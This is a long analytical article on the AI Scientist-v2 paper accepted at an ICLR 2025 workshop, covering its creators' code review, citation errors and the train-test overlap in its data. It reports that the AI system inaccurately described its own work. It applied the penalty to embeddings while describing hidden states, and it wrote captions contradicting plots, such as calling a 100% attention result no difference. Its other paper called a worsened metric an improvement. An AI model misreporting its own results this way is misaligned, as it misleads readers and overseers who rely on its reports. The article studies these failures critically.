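# Sakana AI's own review of the AI-generated paper accepted at an ICLR 2025 workshop

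## The accepted paper and how the team came to review it

In early 2025 an AI system, The AI Scientist-v2, wrote a short machine learning paper that scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's three leading conferences. The researchers who built the system then reviewed the paper themselves, as if it were a submission to the main conference, and checked the code that produced its results. They judged it good enough for the workshop but not for the main conference.

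The main track is the most selective part of a conference, and its papers count as full publications. A workshop is a smaller event attached to the conference, with its own reviewers and a lower bar for acceptance, where researchers present preliminary work. The team came from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the University of Oxford.

### The experiment

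The technical report *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a broad topic into a finished paper. The system drafts research ideas and searches a literature database to check whether they are new. For a given idea, it writes a first working program, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and then runs ablations (repeat runs that change or remove one component to see how much it matters). At each stage it grows a tree of program variants, debugging those that crash and refining those that run, and carries the best one forward. Then it plots the results and writes the text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave feedback on results and figures, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 revised the draft. Each paper took between several hours and 15 hours, the limit the team had set. No human edited the code,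 results, figures or text, but team members chose which ideas to pursue and which finished papers to submit.

The team submitted three papers, all to a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), which in 2025 was about challenges in applied deep learning. On the workshop's home page, *Why don’t deep learning approaches always deliver as expected* (2025), the organisers argue that publication favours methods that work on standard benchmarks and that the field lacks a place to collect the cases where methods break down. In their call for papers, they asked for a use case, a solution from the deep learning literature, a description of how that solution fell short, and an investigation of why. The main text could be up to four pages long. Authors could add an appendix of any length, but reviewers did not have to read it.

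The reviewers knew that an experiment was under way. ICBINB's *Reviewer guidelines* (2025) told them that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, without naming the three, and gave them until February 11 to opt out of reviewing such papers. In two passages of its technical report, the team writes that reviewers had this information in advance, but in a third it writes that they learned of the experiment only after peer review. The third passage may refer to the details of the experiment. The organisers' notice shows that the general warning came first.

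Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist* (2025), the experiment's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists the reviewers' scores out of ten. The accepted paper received 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. A paper on detecting crop pests received 3, 7 and 4. A paper on how wrong labels in training data affect a model's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right) received 3, 3 and 3. The pest paper's highest score matched the accepted paper's. With only three scores per paper, different reviewers could have changed the results in either direction.

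"Accepted" is also a loose description, because the paper passed its reviewers but nobody made a final decision on it. The team, the workshop organisers and the ICLR leadership had agreed beforehand to withdraw any AI-generated paper after review, whatever its scores, because researchers had not yet settled whether such work belongs in the published record. The paper therefore never went through a meta-review, in which the organisers make the final judgement on a paper after the reviewers have scored it. Sakana AI's announcement of the result, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), concedes that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, adds that according to the organisers the paper would in all likelihood have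 been accepted, so the word is fair as shorthand.

### What the paper claims

The accepted paper, *Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization* (2025), tests whether a change to the training objective would help neural networks with compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that were each present in training. A child who can work out 3+4 and 7\*2 does not need a separate lesson for 3\*2, but a neural network often does.

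The network evaluates arithmetic expressions such as "3+4", taking in one symbol at a time. It first converts each symbol into an embedding, a learned list of numbers that is the same wherever the symbol occurs. The embeddings then go into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory called the hidden state. The hidden state depends on every symbol processed so far, so the hidden state after "4" in "3+4" generally differs from the one after "4" in "7\*4". A last layer turns the final hidden state into a single number, the network's answer.

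Ordinary training pushes the network to reduce its main loss, here the mean squared error between its answers and the true results. The paper adds a regularization term, a penalty that is supposed to push the network towards some desired property. With $h_t$ as the hidden state after symbol $t$ and $T$ as the number of symbols, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert^2$$

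and the network trains on

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda L_{\text{comp}}.$$

For "3+4" there are three symbols and so two jumps, from the state after "3" to the state after "+", and from there to the state after "4". The penalty is the average of their squared sizes. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the baseline with no penalty at all. (The formula refers to hidden states. Whether the program did too became one of the team's main complaints.)

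The method section's only explanation of why small jumps should make a network more compositional is that the penalty encourages "additive representations", which are a simple form of compositionality. This explanation is one sentence long, with no derivation or citation.

The experiments trained the network on 1,000 random expressions, going through them 30 times, and tested it on 200 that the paper describes as "not seen during training". The team's later check of the code cast doubt on that description. The baseline got about 84% of the test set right, counting an answer as correct if it fell within a tolerance of the true value. Raising $\lambda$ shrank the jumps, as intended, but test accuracy did not improve and in some runs it fell. Performance also dropped as the expressions used more operators, with or without the penalty.

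An appendix covers further variations. The AI Scientist-v2 tried embeddings of four sizes, from 16 to 128 numbers, and several rates of dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. It also replaced the LSTM with a simpler recurrent network and added an attention layer, which lets the network weigh all positions in the input when forming its answer. According to the paper's text, none of these changes solved the problem.

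The conclusion suggests that the penalty may conflict with the main objective, so that the network keeps its jumps small but fits the data less well, or that the penalty may measure something other than the kind of compositionality that generalization needs. The paper also acknowledges that its synthetic data may not capture the difficulties of real tasks. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations, which is a weakness in a paper for a workshop about why things fail.

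A negative result is most informative when the method could have passed the test and passing would have meant something. The original idea, which Yamada and colleagues print in full, was stronger on this count. The plan was to train standard sequence-to-sequence networks with attention on SCAN and COGS, two benchmarks built specifically to measure compositional generalization. In SCAN, a network must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in COGS it must turn English sentences into logical formulas. The plan also included machine translation, semantic parsing (turning questions into database queries), and a comparison with rival methods. The accepted paper has none of these and relies instead on arithmetic expressions like 3+4. The prompt for the system's first program called for a simple working implementation before anything sophisticated, which may explain the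 toy task, but the later stages were supposed to build on that start.

The paper also fits the workshop's call only loosely. The call asked for a solution from the literature that had given disappointing results in some application. The system invented both the method that gave disappointing results and the application for it.

### What the workshop reviewers wrote

Two of the three reviewers let the team publish their reviews. The third, who gave a 6, did not answer the request.

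The reviewer who gave the 7 reported a confidence of 4, meaning confident but not absolutely certain. This reviewer liked the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state and thought the paper's careful comparison of its method with a good baseline showed why the penalty did not work as hoped. The reviewer also valued the finding about operators because it raises the question of whether a different architecture would help more than a penalty. The reviewer asked for an experiment, or just a picture, to give some intuition about why the penalty should encourage compositionality; a test on transformers, the attention-based architecture behind current language models; and a clearer link between the penalty and the material on operators, because the two seemed disconnected in the introduction.

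The other published review is two paragraphs long. The reviewer gave the paper a 6 with a confidence of 2, which on the review form means it is quite likely that the reviewer "did not understand central parts of the ...". The reviewer thought the paper fitted the workshop's theme very well and would be interesting to discuss there, and asked for experiments on other tasks.

Yamada and colleagues also summarise all three reviews together. They say the reviewers praised the clear presentation of an informative negative result and recommended acceptance, but wanted a better justification of the penalty, architectures other than the LSTM, and tasks beyond synthetic arithmetic. They attribute the request for justification to all the reviewers, though the second review as printed doesn't include it.

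The more favourable reviewer also objected that the paper tested only one architecture, and wanted transformers because of their attention mechanism. Yet the appendix includes both the simpler recurrent network and the LSTM with attention. The reviewer probably skipped the appendix, as the guidelines allowed. This limits what the scores show about the paper, because some of the errors the team later flagged are in the appendix. Neither published review questions how the data were made or whether the figures support the text.

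### What the critique consists of

The team reviewed all three papers as if they were submissions to the ICLR main track, noting problems and suggesting how the author could fix them. For the accepted paper, they produced three documents.

The inline comments are margin notes on particular sentences, citations and captions in the paper. Some correct small slips in the list of settings, and others dispute a conclusion. The written review follows the form of a conference review, with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, suggestions for further experiments, and scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. It also gives two overall scores, one by workshop standards and one by conference standards. For the code review, the team examined how the program generated the arithmetic expressions, computed the penalty and counted correct answers, and then re-ran one of the experiments on harder numbers.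 A reader with only the PDF could have written most of the inline comments, but the code review required access to the program. The guidelines for workshop reviewers did not include examining it.

All three documents are in Appendix C.1 of the technical report, next to the original idea, and the main text has a shorter version of the assessment. The team had already linked its review of each paper on the GitHub page, beside one by an AI reviewer, and invited outsiders to add their own criticism. The supplement to the *Nature* article includes an analysis of all three papers. At least one outside reader, who signs as "liu", has added notes to a copy of the annotated paper.

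According to the author contributions in the technical report, Yutaro Yamada, Robert Lange and Shengran Hu read candidate papers to select the submissions and checked their code. Yamada and Lange wrote the detailed analyses, and Cong Lu and Jeff Clune also evaluated submissions. The work was slow. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, the abstract of a talk at the same workshop, Yamada listed the time it takes to verify AI output among the remaining challenges.

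The reviewers were not independent. Yamada coded the core of the system, Lange adapted it to the workshop, and both helped to pick the paper they then criticised. They had reasons to judge it leniently, but they also had access to the program and published enough of it, along with their comments, for others to test most of their findings.

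## Citation errors and a misdescribed method

When Sakana AI announced the result, it illustrated its review with a comment on a single citation. The accepted paper describes its model as an LSTM-based network and cites *Deep Learning*, a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. In the inline comment, the company asked instead for a citation of the 1997 paper in which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM. It called such errors "embarrassing".

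The error is real but small. The textbook explains LSTMs, so a reader who looked it up would find the right network, and the sentence isn't about who invented it. In their written review, the team accurately described the problem as citing a textbook instead of the original paper. In their supplement, Lu and colleagues overstate the error by accusing the paper of attributing the invention of the LSTM to Goodfellow.

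### Wrong, missing and invented sources

In the inline comments, the team also objects to a citation of MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a 2017 method by Chelsea Finn and colleagues that trains a network to pick up new tasks from a few examples. The introduction of *Compositional Regularization* lists MAML among earlier efforts to improve compositional generalization, which the team thought "does not seem entirely appropriate". Adapting quickly to a new task is a different problem from recombining known parts. The citation may be left over from the system's original plan, which included a comparison with meta-learning methods that is not in the paper.

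The inline comments miss another citation problem, which undermines the paper's claim to be new. The introduction cites Yongjing Yin and colleagues (2023) as an example of adding regularization terms to shape what a network learns. A page later, the related-work section mentions the same study, then says the present work "differs by directly incorporating an explicit regularization term". By the paper's own account, earlier work already had the feature that is supposed to set it apart. A main-track reviewer would probably care more about this than about the LSTM reference.

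The team called the related-work section incomplete and too general. It names five works in two short paragraphs. The paper cites neither SCAN nor COGS, the two benchmarks the original plan relied on. Emmy Liu, an outside reader who works on language models, complains in her notes on the annotated copy (signed "liu") that the paper leaves out research that would have directly motivated it, such as findings that tree-structured representations help networks generalize.

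In all the team's examples from the accepted paper, the system either cited a real source in the wrong place or left out a relevant one. An invented source would be worse, because a reader who tried to check it would find nothing. Yamada and colleagues still compare the system's citation errors to "hallucination", the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently, and the *Nature* article by Lu and colleagues counts inaccurate citations as a type of hallucination. The supplement lists invented references among the failures the team saw across both versions of the system.

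Software can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but a lookup would not have flagged the Goodfellow textbook or the MAML paper, since both exist. Recognizing that they are the wrong sources requires knowing what each work is about. The system gathers its references from the Semantic Scholar database over 20 rounds of searching and writes a justification for each one. This should make invented sources rarer, but it does little to prevent the system from plausibly justifying the wrong source.

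The team's own screening of citations was also mostly mechanical. Lu and colleagues report that the accepted paper was one of 24 write-ups of the same idea, and that team members inspected drafts for "citation integrity". Their example is the "[?]" that appears when a citation has no matching entry in the bibliography. The submitted paper on label noise still had several of these marks, and one workshop reviewer gave them as a reason for calling it unfinished.

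The accepted paper's bibliography has two more oddities among its eight entries. One entry lists its authors as Carolyn Qu, Rodrigo Nieto, "Mentor" and John Hewitt, with a stray bullet point before "Mentor". Presumably the original labelled Hewitt "Mentor" and some program parsed the label as an author. The entry for the textbook lists Yoshua Bengio twice. Both look like faulty records that the system copied without checking.

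*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) independently tested the system's first version, which needed a code template written by humans, using GPT-4o on a topic in recommender systems. That version's citation record was clearly poorer. The seven papers it completed had a median of five references each, and only 5 of their 34 references were from 2020 or later. The accepted paper alone has five references that recent, out of eight. This comparison somewhat favors the newer system, because Beel and colleagues counted every paper the old one finished, while Sakana's team had picked the best of 24 write-ups.

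Some of the faults are the same in both versions. Beel and colleagues found frequent citations of the Goodfellow textbook and irrelevant citations in the related-work sections. One paper on "e-fold cross-validation", a way of testing models with fewer repeat runs, cited none of the existing papers on the method, although Semantic Scholar listed them under that exact name. Beel and colleagues report hallucinated numbers in the results, not hallucinated references.

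### What the program penalised

The citation errors are embarrassing, but they leave the experiment intact. The misdescribed method is more serious. According to the paper's formula, the penalty averages the squared jumps that the LSTM's hidden state $h_t$ makes from one symbol to the next. When the team inspected the code, they found that the program applies the penalty to the embeddings instead, before the LSTM has processed anything. With $e_t$ for the embedding of symbol $t$, and 64 numbers in each embedding, the printed code computes, for each expression,

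$$L_{\text{code}} = \frac{1}{64\,(T-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert e_{t+1}-e_t\rVert^2.$$

The confusion probably started with a variable name. The training loop stores an expression's embeddings in a variable called `hidden_states` and passes it to the function that computes the penalty. The function accepts any sequence of vectors, so the code runs without an error. The LSTM's actual hidden states stay inside the model, which returns only its final answer. Lu and colleagues explain in their notes on the label-noise paper that the system has access to its experiment code when it writes the text. If it relied on the variable name, it would describe the method as the accepted paper does.

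Take the expression "3+5". The program looks up three embeddings, for "3", "+" and "5", and the penalty is based on two distances:

$$\lVert e_{+}-e_{3}\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert e_{5}-e_{+}\rVert^2.$$

Training therefore pulls the embeddings of "3" and "+" towards each other, and those of "+" and "5". The expression "5+3" gets the same penalty. These distances don't depend on the LSTM's weights, so the penalty doesn't directly affect how the LSTM combines 3 and 5 into 8.

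The penalty is zero when all symbols have the same embedding, but such a network would give the same answer to "3+5" and "9\*9". The penalty therefore conflicts with the main loss, which pushes the network to distinguish the symbols so that it can answer correctly.

There is also a way to lower the penalty without changing the network's behaviour at all. Before the LSTM does anything else with an embedding, it multiplies it by a set of input weights. Suppose that training halves every number in every embedding and doubles the input weights. The products stay the same, and so does every answer the network gives. But the distances between embeddings have halved, so the squared distances are a quarter of what they were. In general, for any factor $c$ other than zero,

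$$W e = \left(\tfrac{1}{c}W\right)(c\,e),$$

and the penalty changes by a factor of $c^2$. With a small enough $c$ it can come as close to zero as one likes. The settings in the paper's appendix include nothing to stop this, such as weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

A network with a low penalty may therefore have become worse at telling its symbols apart, or it may compute exactly what it did before with smaller numbers. Both cases would look the same in the paper's plots of the penalty. Both might also happen to some degree during the 30 passes through the training data, which could explain why a heavier penalty made the training loss slightly worse. Reporting the distances between embeddings alongside their overall size would have helped show which occurred.

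The factor of 64 is a separate discrepancy that the team's comments do not mention. The paper's formula adds up the squared differences across all 64 numbers in a vector and averages only over the jumps between symbols. The code averages over both, so for the same $\lambda$, its penalty is 64 times weaker than the formula implies. The paper's default of $\lambda = 0.1$ corresponds to about 0.0016 in the formula, and even the largest weight it lists, 1.0, corresponds to about 0.016. Someone who reimplemented the method from the text, with embeddings in place of hidden states, would get a much stronger penalty than the system tested.

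The negative result is therefore narrower than the title suggests. The experiment gives some evidence that a fairly weak pull between the embeddings of neighbouring symbols does not help a small LSTM with arithmetic, but none about the penalty on hidden states that the paper describes. A workshop reviewer liked the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state, but the program had not run that experiment.

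The team had a chance to catch this before submission, because one of the criteria for choosing papers, according to Lu and colleagues, was whether the code correctly implemented the proposed idea. The original proposal, which Yamada and colleagues print, was to penalise departures from "predefined compositional patterns", and the accepted paper's introduction still describes something similar. Both versions of the penalty are less ambitious, since their formulas only compare neighbours and contain no patterns.

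In the review, the team treated the mismatch mainly as a problem of wording. They recommended writing $e_t$ instead of $h_t$, referring to embeddings explicitly and adding the code as an appendix. They also suggested further runs with the penalty applied to the LSTM's hidden states, which is the more useful proposal because it would test what the paper says it tested. (One of their own comments recommends the phrase "embedding hidden state", which would hardly have made things clearer.)

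### Could the idea have worked?

Even with the notation corrected, the paper would only assume, not explain, that either penalty makes a network more compositional. It calls the penalty "compositional loss", and when the loss falls, it concludes in a caption that the penalty "effectively enforces compositionality". The team called this "a stretch", because the paper never showed that a lower loss goes with more compositionality. In the baseline, the penalty's value stays roughly level during training, and the paper concludes that the network does not develop compositional representations without help. The team said the plot does not support this conclusion either.

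As an independent measure, the team proposed linear probes, which are simple models trained on a network's internal numbers to find out what information they contain. If a probe can recover the digit 3 from those numbers, the network has kept it in a usable form. The team suggested training probes on the embeddings, or plotting the embeddings in two or three dimensions, and comparing several penalties across tasks. But probes on the embeddings would reveal little about compositionality, because a symbol's embedding is the same wherever the symbol occurs and so has no information about how the symbols around it combine. It would be better to probe the hidden state after "3+" to test whether both the digit and the operator can still be recovered, including for pairs absent from training.

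The paper's only argument for the penalty is that small changes in the hidden state encourage "additive representations", but this doesn't follow. In an additive representation, each symbol makes its own fixed contribution, so reading "5" would shift the hidden state by the same amount whatever came before. This requires the shifts to be consistent, but they can be any size, and even tiny shifts can depend entirely on context.

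Additivity would also be the wrong goal for part of this task. The network's last layer can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state. If the hidden state were itself a sum of separate contributions, the answer would be too, with one term for each symbol:

$$\text{answer} = g(\text{first digit}) + g(\text{operator}) + g(\text{second digit}).$$

That can work for addition, such as 3+5, but not for multiplication, where changing the second digit from 4 to 5 has to add 3 to the answer if the first digit is 3, and 7 if the first digit is 7. A network with the intended representation would get most products wrong.

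Liu reached a similar verdict with a shorter argument in *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists*, an April 2025 post on her blog, Idle Words. Taking the formula as printed, she points out that a constant hidden state would satisfy it perfectly. A network whose memory never changes does not respond to its input, whereas compositionality requires the output to depend on the inputs in a specified way. She therefore thinks the idea is fundamentally flawed, whatever the details of the experiment.

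She did look for a charitable reading. The meaning of an idiom such as "raining cats and dogs" does not come from its individual words, so the hidden state may have to change sharply when the network reaches the end of the phrase. A penalty on large changes would discourage that. But she argues that discouraging one kind of non-compositional behaviour does not by itself promote compositional behaviour. She knew about the embedding version from the team's comments, but thought it made "even less sense" and declined to consider it further.

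The constant hidden state is a good warning sign, but on its own it is weaker evidence than Liu suggests, because many useful penalties have a useless minimum. Weight decay is lowest when every weight is zero and the network computes nothing, yet it often helps, because the main loss keeps the weights away from zero. There has to be a reason to expect a penalty to favour the better networks among those that fit the data. For a penalty on change over time, there is such a reason in video, where neighbouring frames usually show nearly the same scene. In "3+5", neighbouring symbols have different functions, and the network has to respond to each of them. Liu's conclusion still holds, mainly because nobody has given a reason to expect the penalty to favour better networks here.

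In her notes on the annotated copy, she also considers arithmetic a bad testbed for the penalty, because "3+400" ought to change the hidden state more than "3+4" does. The accepted paper's task has no numbers as large as 400, but the same problem arises with 3+9 and 3+1, whose answers differ by 8. She also suggests basing the penalty on a parse tree, a diagram of which parts of an expression combine first. In "(3+4)\*2", the tree groups 3 with 4 before adding the 2 to the group. That would at least put some compositional structure into the penalty, but testing it properly would require longer expressions than "3+5", which has only one step.

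Liu gave the paper 2 out of 10, well below either of the team's overall scores, and wrote in Idle Words that Sakana's review "oddly focuses on minor details". This is partly unfair, because the discovery about the embeddings is not a minor detail, and the team needed the program to make it. The team also questioned whether the penalty measured compositionality at all. But Liu spent only about five minutes reading as far as the method section and, reviewing for a blog, did not need to weigh the paper against others.

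She is right about the emphasis, however. In the written review, the team conceded that the reasoning behind the penalty was "not immediately clear", but they put this under strengths, in a sentence that goes on to call the approach an "interesting avenue". They listed the vague description, the references, the captions and the limited experiments as weaknesses, but not the missing rationale. The workshop reviewer who asked for more intuition had given that problem more weight.

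In the later supplement to the *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues move the lack of a convincing theoretical justification to the top of the list, call it "a primary weakness" and ask why penalising differences between embeddings should improve generalization. They conclude that the main idea is "not well-motivated for a main conference". They still credit the paper with valuable insights, so their verdict is much milder than Liu's, but they now share her main objection.

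## What the code review found about the data and the results

The experiment in *Compositional Regularization* only works if the 200 test expressions were new to the network. If the network has already trained on 3\*2, it may remember that the answer is 6, so a correct answer doesn't show that it can handle new combinations. The team found that the code did nothing to keep the test expressions out of the training data.

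### Train-test overlap

The program generates its training and test data with the same function, which picks two numbers from 1 to 9 at random, picks one operator from a given set, and joins them into an expression such as "3+5". There are 81 ordered pairs of numbers, so with $k$ operators the function can produce at most $81k$ different expressions. The program never checks whether the same expression appears in both the training and test data.

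Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times with addition and multiplication, drawing 1,000 training expressions and 200 test expressions each time. They report that, on average, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

That would be a serious flaw, but the true overlap is almost certainly much larger. The calculation that follows is not in the team's review, but it needs only the printed function. Two operators allow 162 expressions. A single random draw misses any particular one of them with probability 161/162, so the chance that it turns up somewhere in 1,000 draws is

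$$1-\left(\tfrac{161}{162}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.998.$$

About 99.8% of the test items should therefore have been in the training data already, leaving fewer than one new item among the 200 on average. In roughly seven runs out of ten, the training set would contain all 162 possible expressions, so no test item could be new.

The 57% probably comes from how the team counted. The test set also contains repeats, because 200 draws from 162 possible expressions give only about 115 different ones. Nearly all of these are also in the training set, and 115 divided by 200 is about 57%. A programmer could easily get this result by converting both lists to sets, which drops the duplicates, and then dividing the number of shared expressions by the full size of the test set. This is an inference, since the appendix does not include the counting script, but the match is close. For 57% of the individual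 test items to be repeats from training, the function would need nearly 1,200 possible expressions instead of 162.

The team's later correction fits this explanation. The technical report gives the available numbers as 0 to 9, although the printed code uses 1 to 9. Lu and colleagues changed the range to 1 to 9 in their supplement and kept the 57% figure. With 0 to 9, the same counting method would have given about 63%.

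The table shows both measures for different numbers of operators, always with 1,000 training and 200 test expressions.

| Operators | Possible expressions | Test items also in training | Distinct shared expressions, divided by 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 162 | 99.8% | 57% |
| 3 | 243 | 98.4% | 67% |
| 4 | 324 | 95.5% | 71% |

The last column rises as operators are added, even though the real overlap falls. More operators allow more possible expressions, which reduces the overlap, but they also lead to fewer repeats within the test set, which raises the count of distinct expressions. With all four operators, about 95% of the test items would still have been in the training data.

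In the supplement, Lu and colleagues blame the system for not removing duplicates from such a small space. But with two operators, deleting every test item that was also in the training set would usually leave an empty test set. The program needed to divide the 162 expressions, say 130 for training and 32 for testing, before drawing its samples. To test compositional generalization, it should also have made sure that 3, 2 and \* each occurred in training but never together as 3\*2.

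The system might have avoided the problem by using a public dataset. Yamada and colleagues prompt it to use datasets from the Hugging Face Hub whenever possible, and these commonly come with predefined training and test splits. For this paper it generated its own data, so it had to make the split itself.

A careful reader might have suspected the overlap from the PDF alone, because 1,000 expressions like "3+4" and "7\*2" can't all be different. But the paper also mentions more complex expressions, which would have made the set of possible expressions look larger. The team did not comment on the words "not seen during training" in their inline comments or mention the overlap in their written review. Only the code review and the summaries based on it mention the overlap.

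### What the test measured

A program that stored every training expression with its answer and looked up the test expressions in that list couldn't combine anything, but with two operators it would score about 99.8% on this test. The baseline network scored about 84%, so most of its errors were not failures to generalize. It got about one in six expressions wrong even though, with two operators, it had trained on each of them about six times per pass, or 185 times over 30 passes.

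This is a particular problem for a paper about a regularization term, because such a penalty usually makes a network fit its training data a little worse in the hope that it will do better on new inputs. If the test contains almost no new inputs, it can't show that benefit. The paper reports that a heavier penalty slightly raised the training loss while test accuracy stayed level or fell, but the results could have looked the same if the penalty had greatly improved generalization. They are therefore very weak evidence about whether the penalty affects compositional generalization, and weaker still because the program penalized the embeddings instead of the hidden states.

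For contrast, *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* describes an experiment in which researchers trained standard networks to draw a blurred spot at a given pair of coordinates, then tested them on regions left out of training. The networks failed there, which the researchers attribute to memorization. A network that memorized its training data would have appeared to succeed on the accepted paper's test.

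The overlap also undermines the paper's second finding, that networks generalize worse as "operator complexity" increases. The printed function, whose opening comment mentions "varying operator complexity", always produces two numbers and one operator, never the longer expressions the phrase suggests, such as 3+4\*2. A larger operator set only adds more expressions of the same length, such as 8-3 or 6/4. Since the training set stays at 1,000, each distinct expression appears about 12 times per pass with one operator but only about three times with four. Worse results are therefore unsurprising, and according to the paper's own caption, the training loss rose as well. If the complexity experiments used this function, they mainly show that a small network has more difficulty fitting a larger set of expressions when each is repeated less often.

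### The attention experiment

In an appendix, the paper compares the baseline LSTM with a version that has an attention layer. According to the text, the two had similar test accuracy, so the difficulty probably lay in "deeper architectural limitations". But in the accompanying figure, the version with attention reached 100%, against about 85% for the baseline. The team wrote in an inline comment that the conclusion "seems wrong".

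The team was also suspicious of a perfect score, so they reran the generated code, once with the original numbers from 1 to 9 and once with numbers from 10 to 19. With the original numbers, the network with attention scored 100% and the baseline 85%. With the larger numbers, they scored 56% and 0%. The team concluded that the original task had been too easy for the network with attention. An expression such as "3+5" has three symbols and a small answer, while "14\*19" has five symbols and a much larger answer.

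The scoring rule behind these numbers is stricter, relative to the size of the answer, for larger answers. The program counts an answer as correct if it is less than 0.5 away from the true value, which is the same as rounding when the true value is a whole number. The team thought this approach made sense, and it does for sums and products of single digits. But 0.5 is about 6% of the answer to 3+5 and only about 0.2% of the answer to 14\*19 (266). A network could be within 1% on every large product and still score zero on those products.

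The rule has the opposite problem with division, which the printed function also supports, because many of the answers lie close together between 0 and 1. A network that always answered 0.6 would get 45 of the 81 possible divisions right. Accuracy on different sets of operators is therefore hard to compare.

The baseline's 0% may have more to do with the size of the answers than with composition. Its last layer computes the output from 64 values between -1 and 1. Adam, the training algorithm listed in the paper, usually changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per step. The listed batch size of 32 and 30 passes give 960 steps, so at the listed learning rate of 0.001, each weight can move by about 1 and the output can't get much above 70. The smallest product in the second run is 10\*10 = 100. If the team kept those settings, the baseline couldn't have gotten the products right,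 however well it had learned the rest.

The 56% accuracy may have a similar explanation. If half of the test expressions were sums, a network could score close to that by solving the sums and missing most of the products. Separate accuracies for each operator would show whether this happened, but the team reports only one overall figure per network.

The second run probably had the overlap problem too. The numbers from 10 to 19 form 100 ordered pairs, so two operators allow 200 expressions, and 1,000 random draws would cover 99.3% of them (about 92% with four operators). Unless the team also changed how the program split the data, which they do not mention, both networks were again tested on expressions from their training set. In that case, the drop from 100% to 56% shows that the larger numbers were harder to fit, not how either network handles new expressions. A better check would have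 kept the numbers from 1 to 9 and withheld some combinations from training.

Still, the team was right that the perfect score is weak evidence about attention in general. Its new results also make the paper's claim look worse than the team acknowledges, because the gap between the networks was 15 percentage points on the easy task and 56 on the hard one. The system had found a change that removed every error on its own test, but its paper, which was about why a network struggles with arithmetic, reported that the change made no real difference.

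### Other mismatches between text, figures and settings

The team made a similar but smaller correction to the paper's claim that larger embeddings did not consistently improve test accuracy. They read the plot as showing that accuracy did improve, although the gains seemed to be levelling off. Both corrections make sense if the test mostly measured how well a network fitted examples it had already seen, since larger embeddings and an attention layer both give it more capacity to do so.

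In a comment on the attention figure, the team suggested how such errors might arise, writing that the caption seemed "strongly influenced by the conclusion in the main text". The system appears to have described the result that would support its argument, regardless of what the plot showed. The workshop's interest in negative results may have encouraged this, since the system had started from the workshop's theme, but nobody has tested that explanation.

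The accepted paper made a good result look like a null result, but the system's papers can also make bad results look good. Lu and colleagues describe a paper by the template-based version of the system in which an error measure rose from 0.090 to 0.093. Lower was better, but the paper called the change a "3.3% improvement".

The AI Scientist-v2 has a safeguard against this. While revising a draft, it gives a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, a screenshot of each figure with its caption and the passages that refer to it. The model is supposed to check that they agree, but this check did not catch the errors in the attention caption or several other captions.

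The caption of the figure on operator complexity is also wrong. It says that final validation accuracy decreases, but the plot shows final validation loss increasing. The team wrote in an inline comment that "the meaning remains roughly the same", but in the written review they called the caption wrong and listed it as a weakness.

The plot shows loss, so it does not support a claim about accuracy. Loss and accuracy often move in opposite directions, but they don't have to. The loss is a squared error, so it depends on how large the answers are. Sums of two digits go up to 18 and products up to 81, so adding multiplication can raise the loss a lot even if the number of correct answers hardly changes.

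The baseline's accuracy has a similar problem. The text and caption put it at about 84%, but the curve in that figure only reaches about 40%. Another figure with a similar setup shows 84%, so the team suspected that the first plot's horizontal axis had been cut short. If so, the penalty curve in the same figure also covers only the early part of training, and the penalty may not have stayed level later.

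The dropout figure is even less informative. Its caption describes results for different dropout rates, but the plot shows only the best configuration. The plot's title lists that configuration's rates as 0.0 for the embeddings, the LSTM and the last layer, so the network used no dropout. This is some evidence that dropout didn't help. But dropout, like the penalty, is meant to improve generalization by giving up some fit to the training data, and this test could hardly detect such an improvement.

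The team also commented "Hard to draw any conclusion from this plot alone" beside a plot of final test accuracy for different penalty weights. The plot matters because the paper's main claim is about how accuracy responds to those weights. Another figure has an unexplained shaded band around its curves, and the team wanted the caption to say that the band represents the standard deviation over "3 or 4 independent runs".

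Several descriptions of the experiment do not match the program:

| What the paper reports | What the team found |
|---|---|
| More complex expressions include nesting | The data had no nesting |
| ReLU activation in the hidden layers | The program did not use ReLU |
| Dropout rates of 0.0, 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.3 instead of 0.2 |
| Penalty weights of 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.01 instead of 0.3 and 0.7 |
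| 30 passes through the training data | Tests with 10, 30 and 50 passes |

The printed code confirms the first two findings. Its list of symbols has digits and four operators but no brackets, so it could not represent an expression like (3+4)\*2. The printed network also has no ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The most important error concerns the penalty weights. The system tried five values, with none between 0.1 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.0, but the paper implies that it tried six, spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. None of these errors would overturn the results by itself, but someone who tried to repeat the experiments from the text would run different experiments.

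Yamada and colleagues found faults similar to the accepted paper's in the submission on label noise. Its text gives a test accuracy of 85%, but the plot shows 75%. A figure that should compare methods for reducing the effects of wrong labels contains no results for those methods.

### What worked

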